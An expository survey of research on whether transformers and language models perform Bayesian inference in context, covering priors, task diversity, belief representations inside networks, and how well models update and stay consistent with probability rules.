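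This reply is right about ridge regression, but it can make the Bayesian claim untestable if defenders can attribute every mismatch to an unusual prior or an imperfect approximation. To be testable, the claim needs a stated prior and observations that would count against it. The rival view has the same problem if its defenders can respond to the failure of plain gradient descent by moving on to GD++, preconditioned steps and Newton's method in turn. The view then amounts to saying that the network runs some algorithm, which is true of any computer program.

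Some observations can separate specific versions of the two claims. We can change the noise in the training data, as Akyürek's team did, change the spread of the inputs, as in the table, or ask for a full forecast instead of a single number. If both variances are 1, the Bayesian forecast for an input of 3 in the first prompt has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.5, with 1 from the noise and 1.5 from uncertainty about the slope. At an input of zero, the variance would be 1. Ridge regression by itself returns only the mean. Networks trained on squared error, including those of Garg, Akyürek and von Oswald, also return a single number, so they can't show this difference.

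Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, use a test that renames the 16 symbols a function acts on. Half the time, the function shifts each symbol by a fixed number of places, wrapping round after the last one. Otherwise it is an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of inputs with outputs. After three examples that share the same shift, the posterior probability that the function is a shift is 0.995. If we rename the symbols and explain the new order, an ideal Bayesian gives the same answers under the new names.

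The researchers compared a transformer's uncertainty with the exact value using entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is (1 bit for a fair coin, 4 bits for 16 equally likely symbols). A transformer trained with ordinary numerals was off by 0.12 bits on average. One trained with new random names in every prompt, and a key at the start showing their order, was off by 1.28 bits and never learned to recognise shifts. Making the network 112 times larger didn't help. A random renaming that stayed fixed throughout training didn't cause this problem.

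Renaming the symbols didn't hurt performance when the functions swapped symbols in pairs, a pattern that a network can detect without arithmetic. The average error was only 0.009 bits, even with random names. Networks could also learn to decode the key on its own, but they failed when they had to combine decoding with arithmetic. The Bayesian answer was equally well defined where networks succeeded and where they failed, so Bayes' rule can't explain the difference. The explanation has to include which operations the network can learn to perform.

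### Traces of belief inside networks

Another way to test the Bayesian claim is to look inside a network for the beliefs that a Bayesian would hold. For example, an observer might start at an unknown point in a sequence that endlessly cycles through a 0, a 1 and a new random bit. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer can be sure that the random bit comes next. After 1 then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The forecast is 1/2 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the position in the cycle differ. If the next symbol is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

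In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models with 3 to 5 states. They calculated the exact probability that a Bayesian would give to each hidden state after seeing each sequence. They then fitted a linear map from the networks' activations (the numbers computed on the way to the output) to these probabilities.

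For one source with three states, the exact beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The map recovered a close copy of this fractal from 64-dimensional activations. The copy emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

A second source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. There are 36 possible beliefs about this source's state, and many of them lead to the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs read from the network closely tracked distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but tracked distances between next-bit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting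 later bits. However, the researchers could read these beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers.

Such traces show that information is present, but not how the network produces or uses it. Shai's team say they did not test whether the network contains a mechanism for Bayesian updating. In a network trained on regression, Akyürek's team could decode Σxy from about the seventh layer and the estimated coefficients from about the twelfth. These quantities fit both accounts, since ridge regression calculates them and they also help determine the posterior. To find out whether a network uses a belief, researchers have to alter that belief and see whether the output changes, as Tsvilodub and colleagues do with a fine-tuned recommendation model.

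In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compare transformers' predictions with exact posteriors and examine the network's parts. In one task, a transformer with 2.67 million weights saw examples from a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, too many to memorise, yet the entropy of the transformer's predictions was off by only 0.003 bits on average. In another task, a similar network tracked a source with five hidden states. Each prompt began by listing new probabilities for how the states changed and which symbols they produced. The average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50. These are the best results; another transformer of about the same size, which the researchers trained for a comparison of architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the tracking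 task.

The researchers argue that the first layer gives each hypothesis its own direction, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses that conflict with the examples, and the late layers refine the remaining uncertainty. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that every layer matters but not that each does the job described. The evidence for separate directions is modest, because their average overlap was 0.052 and random directions in the same space would overlap by only 0.082.

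The result is clearer for a variant without attention in its top two layers, whose error was only 0.0016 bits over 20 steps but 1.79 bits over 50. Networks can thus have almost the same outputs on sequences of the training length while using procedures that give very different outputs on longer ones. Networks with different architectures can also perform similarly. On the pairing task, an LSTM, which has no attention, came about as close to the exact posterior as a transformer did. This supports the distinction between what a network computes and how it does so, and Agarwal's team describe their own claim as one about inputs and outputs.

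### From small networks to language models

Most of these networks have a few million weights, and the researchers who trained them knew exactly what had generated the data. Language models are much larger, and researchers don't know exactly what generated their training data. Shai and colleagues expect that a full set of beliefs about the source of natural language would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a model could hold only a compressed version. Agarwal's team call it an open question whether large models contain the structures they found.

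Recent work has begun to close the gap. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear map fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. The text looked natural, but its hidden variable was still artificial. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the idea to large language models.

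Dalal and colleagues also gave their pair-swapping task to five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old. The models became more certain as they saw more examples, and their probabilities moved in the right direction. But their average errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small transformer trained on the task with the same numerals. The researchers treat this gap as a rough estimate because they had to reconstruct the forecasts from the five most probable tokens or from 20 samples. The gap may also partly reflect the prompt, which stated that the function was one-to-one but not that half of the functions swapped symbols in pairs. A perfect Bayesian with a different prior would also have missed the reference answer.

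## Which prior a trained model uses

Calling a model Bayesian says little about its predictions until we name its prior. Suppose developers train a model only on tosses of two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prompt then shows six heads in ten tosses. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds end at 16 to 1. The posterior predictive probability of heads is

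16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17 ≈ 0.76

A model with a uniform prior over biases should follow Laplace's rule and predict 7/12, or about 0.58. Both models apply Bayes' rule correctly. The two-coin model predicts better if the coin is one of the original two, but if the coin is new and has a bias of 0.6, more evidence makes that model's predictions worse. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts 0.80, while the uniform model predicts 0.60.

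The two priors lead to nearly the same predictions on short prompts. After a single head, the models predict another head with probability 0.68 and 0.67, and after five heads in ten tosses, both predict heads with probability exactly 1/2.

By the log-loss derivation, a model trained on two coins should end up with the two-coin prior. Real networks don't always do this.

### Solving tasks outside the training set

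*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of tasks a transformer saw in training. Each task was a linear function of 8 variables. The researchers drew a fixed set of these functions from a normal distribution before training. Each training prompt used one function from the set, with new inputs and noise, and contained up to 16 examples.

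They compared the transformer with the Bayesian predictors for two priors. If the prior contains only the training tasks, the posterior mean is a weighted average of their coefficients wᵢ:

w = Σ wᵢ × exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), summed over training tasks

Here Eᵢ is the squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. This predictor corresponds to the two-coin model. If the prior is the whole normal distribution, the posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, which corresponds to the uniform model.

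With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the training-task predictor, so it did well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much faster than the training-task predictor did. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new problems about as well as ridge regression, which the training-task predictor could not do.

The researchers located a threshold in the number of training tasks by adding data while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With up to 16,384 tasks, more data per task pushed the network towards the training-task predictor, as one would expect. With 32,768 or more, it pushed the network towards ridge regression.

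Raventós's team called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the training-task predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The network did worse than it could have on its training tasks, and this let it solve new ones. The transformer also did better than a predictor that blurred each training task into a small cloud of similar tasks, even when the team chose the amount of blur that worked best on new problems. This suggests that the network's success is not fully explained by training tasks being stored imprecisely in this way.

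The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and penalising large weights in training also lowered it. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

These results refute the claim that a trained transformer always uses its training tasks as its prior. Its predictions could still reflect a different prior, since ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer under a normal prior.

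### Two priors and a shifting weight

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this point in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They describe two Bayesian predictors with different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor's prior is the full distribution from which those tasks were drawn. Since both are Bayesian, they think it is more useful to ask which assumptions make a network's behaviour Bayesian.

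They trained transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks:

- In balls and urns, the network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. This is the coin problem with more than two outcomes.
- In linear regression, the set-up follows that of Raventós's team.
- In classification, the network sees noisy items with labels, then has to label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor ignores the prompt and recalls the label from training, while the generalising predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt.

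In all three settings, networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalised and then, with more training, memorised. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) had reported the same reversal in the regression problem. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell to the level of ridge regression and later rose.

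Wurgaft's team explain the shift by treating training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities. The researchers estimated these by writing each predictor as a short program and compressing it together with any data it needs. The memorising program must include a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The network's predicted output is the average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

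Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 1, α is 1/2, the loss advantage of memorising is 0.01 and the complexity term is 10. The log odds are then 0.01 × √N − 10, which reaches zero at 1 million steps. The weight on memorising is 12% at 640,000 steps and 88% at 1.44 million. Adding tasks raises the complexity term and usually shrinks the loss advantage. If the complexity term doubles and the loss advantage halves, the crossover moves to 16 million steps. With enough tasks, the crossover would come later than anyone trains, so there appears to be a threshold number of tasks above which the model doesn't memorise.

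The formula has three free parameters. α sets how quickly the returns to further training diminish, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall strength of the evidence. Wurgaft's team fitted these parameters to the networks' outputs on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing. They repeated this for 72 configurations, each with 11 training runs. The formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs in regression and agreed with them 92% of the time in classification. In balls and urns the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical ordering.

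### Could the account have failed?

If α were 0 and β were 1, the formula would describe ordinary Bayesian updating with a standard preference for short programs. But Wurgaft and colleagues report that without α, the formula predicts the shift to memorising much too early, and without β, it penalises complexity much too sharply. The version that fits therefore describes a learner that makes less and less use of each new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't prescribe that, so they conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given these constraints.

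The complexity measure also failed in three classification configurations, where the networks memorised small sets of items although the two programs compressed to about the same size. The researchers multiplied the generalising program's code size by five in those cases and reported this as a limitation. They also excluded the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network.

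The formula implies that the weight on memorising eventually reaches 1 wherever memorising has the lower training loss. In some networks, it levelled off well short of 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the network's parameters, brought these networks closer to the predicted path, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

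A stricter test would use prompts from new tasks. The formula sets the weights on the two predictors during training and keeps them fixed while the network processes a prompt, but the prompt is also evidence about how to weight them. The sequence with 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 8,500 times as probable under the uniform prior as under the two-coin prior. After seeing it, a Bayesian who started with equal weight on the two priors would predict heads with probability 0.60, whereas a fixed equal average of the two predictors gives 0.70. Wurgaft's team tested their formula only on prompts from training tasks, where this difference matters less, and they propose testing new tasks next.

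The two teams also disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for up to two million steps and found that they kept approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks were approaching both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but were approaching the memorising predictor faster. They expect such networks to memorise eventually, but this is an extrapolation.

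Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, support that expectation for balls and urns, with a theory that has no fitted parameters. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type of ball. The training data needed to learn this rule depends on the number of types, K, and not on the number of urns, D. The memorising predictor needs a table of about D × K probabilities. With N training sequences of T balls each, even the best possible learner has an average excess loss, in natural-log units, of about

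D × (K − 1) / (2 × N × T)

With 512 urns and 32 types, the table has about 16,000 entries, while the counting rule comes from a family with about 1,000 adjustable numbers. The network therefore learns the rule first and switches to the table once it has seen far more training balls than the table has entries. Trained transformers learned each on close to the predicted timescale. With unlimited data and training, any sufficiently flexible network eventually memorises the urns, so generalisation in this setting is a temporary stage that lasts longer when there are more urns.

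The timing of the shift is better evidence than a close fit, because the theory predicted it in advance. It also makes the word "Bayesian" less important, because the amount of data each predictor needs explains the shift without treating training as a choice between hypotheses.

### Where a preference for simple hypotheses comes from

In Wurgaft's account, training favours simpler predictors. A trained model may also prefer simple hypotheses when it reads a prompt, and Panwar and colleagues traced this preference to the training data.

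Researchers trained transformers on curves built from waves of different frequencies. When every training curve could contain all ten frequencies, the network showed no preference among them after two examples. They then trained a network on a mixture in which the highest allowed frequency varied from 1 to 10, so every curve could contain frequency 1 but only a tenth could contain frequency 10. This network favoured low frequencies when given few examples and recovered the right ones when given enough. The preference reversed when the training mixture was weighted towards high frequencies, which a fixed bias towards smooth curves would not explain.

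The same paper tests whether networks handle mixtures of task families as a Bayesian would. In one mixture, every task was a linear function of 10 inputs whose first coefficient was 3 in one family and −3 in the other. The Bayesian answer is a posterior-weighted average of the two families' predictions. The transformer's errors matched those of this average almost exactly at every prompt length, and the coefficients implied by its answers matched just as closely. Panwar's team argue that the network therefore doesn't need to recognise the family before solving the task, because the average does both at once. However, matching outputs can't rule out a two-step method.

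*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves that, for mixtures of regression families, uncertainty about which family a task comes from shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so it should matter only briefly. The theorem assumes that the new task comes from the training mixture.

Networks can also learn function families that were not in their training mixture. Panwar's team defined each family by choosing 10 of the 55 possible products of two inputs, which gives about 29 billion families. Networks trained on 10 families failed on others. As the number of training families grew into the thousands, networks did equally well on seen and unseen families, though their performance on the seen ones fell somewhat. Raventós's team found the same pattern for single functions.

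### Making the prior adjustable

In all these experiments, training fixes the prior, and a user who wants a different one has to retrain the network. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) instead supplies the prior through the prompt. Before the task's own examples, the network reads 20 other datasets of 50 examples each, from tasks drawn from the same prior. In the coin problem, this would mean showing the model tosses of 20 other coins from the same bag. If each of those coins lands heads about 20% or about 80% of the time, then after six heads in ten tosses of the new coin, the model should give the next toss a probability of heads near 0.76. If their biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability should be near 0.58.

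The researchers trained a small transformer on regression tasks whose average coefficient varied between −8 and 8 from one prompt to the next. Its forecasts were nearly identical to those of an exact method that knew the form of the prior and inferred the average from the same 20 datasets. They also calculated the forecasts a network would make if it mistakenly treated the extra datasets as more examples of the task at hand. The transformer's forecasts were much closer to the correct Bayesian ones than to these.

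With this method, the network still depends on its training, which now sets a prior over priors. Networks trained on priors that rarely produce extreme coefficients coped with somewhat more extreme priors. They failed on priors so extreme that the variance is undefined, until training included similar ones. The exact method failed in much the same cases when it had the same limited assumptions.

On real temperature records, adding two related datasets to the prompt helped only when they were still relevant to the task. Adding them lowered the log loss by 0.31 when the training data covered a whole year, but raised it by 7.5 when the network trained on data from January to June and was tested on July to December.

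### What we can infer about web text

Nobody knows the training tasks for a model trained on web text, so we can't calculate the memorising predictor or count the tasks. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks or measure their diversity. We therefore can't apply their threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 tasks to these models, although their experiments suggest that more varied text may help with new tasks more than additional text of the same kind.

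We also can't infer the prior from the frequencies in the training text. In the experiments above, networks trained on the same set of tasks behaved as if they had different priors, depending on their size and how long they had trained. A model's success at a task that looks new is weak evidence of a broad prior, because the training text may contain something similar, and failure at a task doesn't show that the text lacked it.

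We can measure how a model behaves with one kind of prompt. For example, we can show it six heads in ten tosses and check whether its forecast is nearer 0.58 or 0.76, then repeat this with other counts to narrow down the priors that fit. Chlon and colleagues compared models this way, and on binary data the Qwen2.5 models came close to a Bayesian with a broad prior. But such measurements never identify the prior completely. Predictions after up to ten tosses depend only on the prior averages of f, f² and so on up to f¹¹, where f is the coin's chance of heads. A prior with just six coins, given the right biases and frequencies, matches all eleven averages of the uniform prior, so the two priors give the same predictions for every prompt of ten tosses or fewer.

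Long continuations give more information about a model's prior than its forecast of the next toss does. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) estimate a network's posterior from the spread of its long continuations, and its prior from continuations of an empty prompt. After five heads in ten tosses, the two-coin and uniform models make the same forecast, but the fraction of heads in each long continuation would be about 0.2 or 0.8 for the two-coin model and usually closer to 0.5 for the uniform model.

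With small transformers, this method recovered the priors used in training. It also gave a puzzling result in regression, where the posterior for a new task matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network really departed from both or whether its sequences weren't exchangeable enough for the method to work. They say it is unknown whether the method transfers to language models, and the drift that Falck's team found in long continuations is a reason to doubt that it does.

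A prior measured this way is also specific to the prompt. In Bayesian terms, the words before the examples are evidence too, much like the 20 extra datasets. A model whose prior puts a coin's bias near 1/2 in a statistics exercise could reasonably have a different prior in a story about a cheating gambler, so a measurement made with one opening may not hold for the other.

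## Whether language models revise their beliefs by the right amount

Bayes' rule determines how far each piece of evidence should move a learner from its prior. In the earlier example of two equally common coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, a single head should raise the probability of the second coin from 0.5 to 0.8. A learner that moves only to 0.6 has updated too little, and one that moves to 0.95 has updated too much. In log odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the first learner gave the toss about 0.3 times its proper weight and the second about twice.

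### Reading a belief

To run this check on a language model, researchers need to measure its beliefs before and after it sees the evidence. The most direct way is to use token probabilities. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, give a model a text such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", look up the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and rescale them to add up to 1. The rescaling ignores all other continuations, and the method requires access to token probabilities, which the team didn't have for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

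Asking for a probability works with any model, but the answers tend to be extreme. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that many stated probabilities lay within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced the share of such answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Extreme answers can hide an update, because a model that starts at 100% can't go higher when it reads supporting evidence.

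Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 answers and a probability near 1/2, the measured frequency is typically off by about 5 percentage points. The frequency also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the program draws from them. At a temperature of 0.5, a token probability of 0.70 becomes a frequency of 0.84.

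These methods can disagree even when the model has made no mistake. A model that estimates a coin's chance of heads at 70% might report that number when asked for it, but always answer "heads" when asked to predict the next toss, because that is the best single guess. Its token probabilities and sampled answers would then both suggest near certainty. Written reasoning can widen the gap, because once a model has written several lines that favour heads, it will almost certainly answer "heads", however uncertain it was at the start.

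Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or the probabilities a model states are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers. According to a review by Steyvers and Peters, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

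For strong models, a stated probability seems to summarise a belief well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the remaining answers more than 90% as well as all the other answers together did. It predicted them much less well for weak models. However, a stated probability can summarise a belief well even if the model reached that belief by a bad update.

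### Coins, dice and curves

Gupta's team measured token probabilities in small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, almost regardless of the bias stated in the prompt. Example tosses worked better than stating the bias, and three were enough to improve the forecasts considerably, but even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias. Among the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger ones did no better.

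The researchers conclude that the models update broadly as a Bayesian would and that most of their errors come from poor priors. Poor priors explain the early errors better than the late ones, because an ordinary prior should have little influence after 100 tosses. If a model starts as though it had already seen seven heads and three tails, and then sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, its forecast under Bayes' rule should be 27/110, or about 0.25.

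Part of the remaining error may come from the way the models weight old evidence. In a further test, Gupta's team showed them 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 tosses of one that did so 25% of the time. They compared the forecasts with a counting rule that shrinks its old counts at every toss. With h = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the rule is

H ← γH + h and T ← γT + (1 − h)

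P(next toss is heads) = H/(H + T)

A toss from k steps ago counts as γᵏ of a toss, so a γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian counting and a smaller γ gives older tosses less weight. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B had a value of 0.88, which means that all past tosses together never carry more weight than about eight new ones. Its instruction-trained version had a value of 0.47, which lowers that limit to about two.

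Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extend the idea to any kind of data by raising the old posterior to the power γ before each update:

P(θ | all data) ∝ P(θ | old data)^γ × P(new data | θ)

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on a die whose favoured face changed halfway through 100 rolls, and on numbers whose mean jumped from 2 to −2. The fitted γ was below 1 for every model. They note that Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) had already reported the general finding that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt.

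Both papers say that instruction-trained models forget faster, but in Gupta's figures Mistral 7B forgets more slowly with that training (0.91) than without it (0.69). The cause of the forgetting is also unclear. Gupta's team found no relation between a model's attention to a stretch of tosses and the quality of its forecast. Zhang's team report a strong correlation for Llama 3.1 8B in their results, but their introduction says the two are unrelated.

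Zhang and colleagues call the models "principled" updaters because the distance between a model and its best-fitting filter was usually less than 13% of the total error. The rest was the distance between the filter and the true source, which includes errors no learner could avoid, such as those just after the die changes. A small percentage is therefore weak evidence of good updating.

Forgetting can be reasonable. In both studies the source did change, and a Bayesian who thought this possible would also give old evidence less weight. Forgetting at the same rate would be a mistake if the source were fixed. With γ at 0.88, forecasts for a fair coin would keep varying by about 13 percentage points, however many tosses the model had seen. Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B was off by only about 4 points on average after 256 observations, so models can't always discount old evidence this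 heavily.

Other models revise their beliefs too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 coin tosses one at a time and compared their token probabilities with Laplace's rule. The small models' probabilities stayed too close to 1/2, while those of larger models often moved towards 0 or 1 when Laplace's rule still gave moderate values. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next toss, so part of the overshoot may come from models giving their best guess instead of estimating the coin's bias. In another task, the models had to infer a film viewer's type from past ratings and then predict a new rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve.

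In poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about their hand. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about opponents' hands from Llama 3.1 70B. These beliefs were slightly closer to a calculation that ignored the bets than to one that used them.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights predict smooth and jagged functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The models saw up to 49 noisy points from each function. As the number of points grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian method for this prior. The errors also stayed well below the expected error of copying the output of the nearest example.

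Good and bad updates can produce similar scores on this test, which limits what it can show. By the variances given in the paper, noise accounts for half of the variation in the outputs. Always answering zero would therefore do at least as well as copying the nearest example, and knowing the function perfectly would give an average error only 29% lower than always answering zero.

Akata's team also tried to identify the models' prior by finding which Gaussian process made the models' predictions most probable. Jagged processes scored best, even on smooth data. But jagged processes make more spread-out forecasts, so the predictions of an actual smooth process also scored better under a jagged one. After a correction for this, smoother processes sometimes scored best, although the models' prior still seemed to favor curves that vary over short distances.

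### Checking a model against its own numbers

For most real evidence nobody knows the exact posterior, but researchers can still check whether a model's posterior follows from its own prior and likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, do this with pairs of possibilities. For example, someone's favourite author might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence might be a remark that the person prefers reading social observers. Bayes' rule requires that

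log posterior odds − log prior odds = log (P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare))

The team calculated both sides from token probabilities for 6,460 combinations. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two sides, where 1 is a perfect score. They tested pretrained-only models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion weights.

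A correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of the line through the same points measures size, and it was below 1 for every model and only 0.48 even for the large Qwen model. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by about 2.7, so a belief that starts at 50% ends at 73% instead of 89%.

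The researchers don't know why the updates were so small. Random error in the likelihoods would flatten the slope, which may be part of the reason. The test also takes the likelihood from a text that names the author before the remark, and the posterior from a text that names the author after it. Bayes' rule links the two only if both orders are equally probable. This is the exchangeability assumption again, and a model could predict real text exactly without satisfying it.

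Inconsistent belief updates need not make a model's answers worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the "information processing gap". Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the final task.

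A model with wrong likelihoods can forecast better by departing from Bayes' rule. For example, a model might treat a symptom as nine times as probable with a disease as without it, when the symptom is only twice as probable. From a starting probability of 50%, Bayes' rule gives 90% with the model's likelihoods and 67% with the correct ones. If the model instead moves to 70%, its forecast is inconsistent with its own likelihoods but more accurate. Perfect consistency would therefore be a poor goal for a model with bad likelihoods.

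Models can also appear consistent with Bayes' rule because they state extreme probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) finds that the posteriors stated by GPT-4o and Claude were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, though the differences were statistically significant. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for almost any prior, so these answers provide little evidence about whether the models can make moderate updates.

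The models Jhang tested include gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash, which are the most recent in any of these studies but not the strongest of late 2026. Each model judged a statement about an everyday scene before and after reading one more sentence, which human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the statement. Across 15 model set-ups, the stated probabilities moved in the marked direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something the model had learned. A Bayesian would also give hearsay less weight, but the annotators marked only directions, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were too large or too small.

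### Bets, animals and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues run the fullest test of updating. They first check whether models' stated probabilities are consistent with each other. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of 1.10. Exactly one bet will pay 1, so they are certain to lose 0.10. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever someone's probabilities violate the basic rules of probability.

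The team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events. When each question came in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced answers that a bookmaker could exploit in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When related questions came in the same conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

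The test is strict because it counts any discrepancy, however small, and the models generated their answers with some randomness. Some questions that were meant to be equivalent also differ slightly, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can answer the opposite question consistently just by subtracting from 1, so consistency within a conversation doesn't show that the model held a stable belief beforehand. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that someone can truthfully report beliefs that violate the rules of probability. In that case the problem is with the beliefs, not the method of reading them.

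Filbry's team then tested updating with the game of twenty questions, using 40 target animals. The model asked yes-or-no questions and kept a changing list of candidates. After each answer, it gave the probability that each candidate fit everything learned so far. The researchers compared these probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of three answers for a tortoise, the weight on "tortoise" should be 0.9³, or about 0.73, before rescaling. The comparison tests only whether the model is consistent, so a model that is wrong about tortoises could still pass.

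Their other environment, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each of five invented worlds contains eight classes of protein, described by eight attributes, and six possible experiments. The names are made up, so the model can't rely on facts from its training. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of every attribute in each class, and the results so far. The model must state a probability for each class and choose the next experiment. In the simple version, each experiment reveals an attribute exactly, and a formula gives the posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and the measurements are noisy, so estimating the posterior requires simulation.

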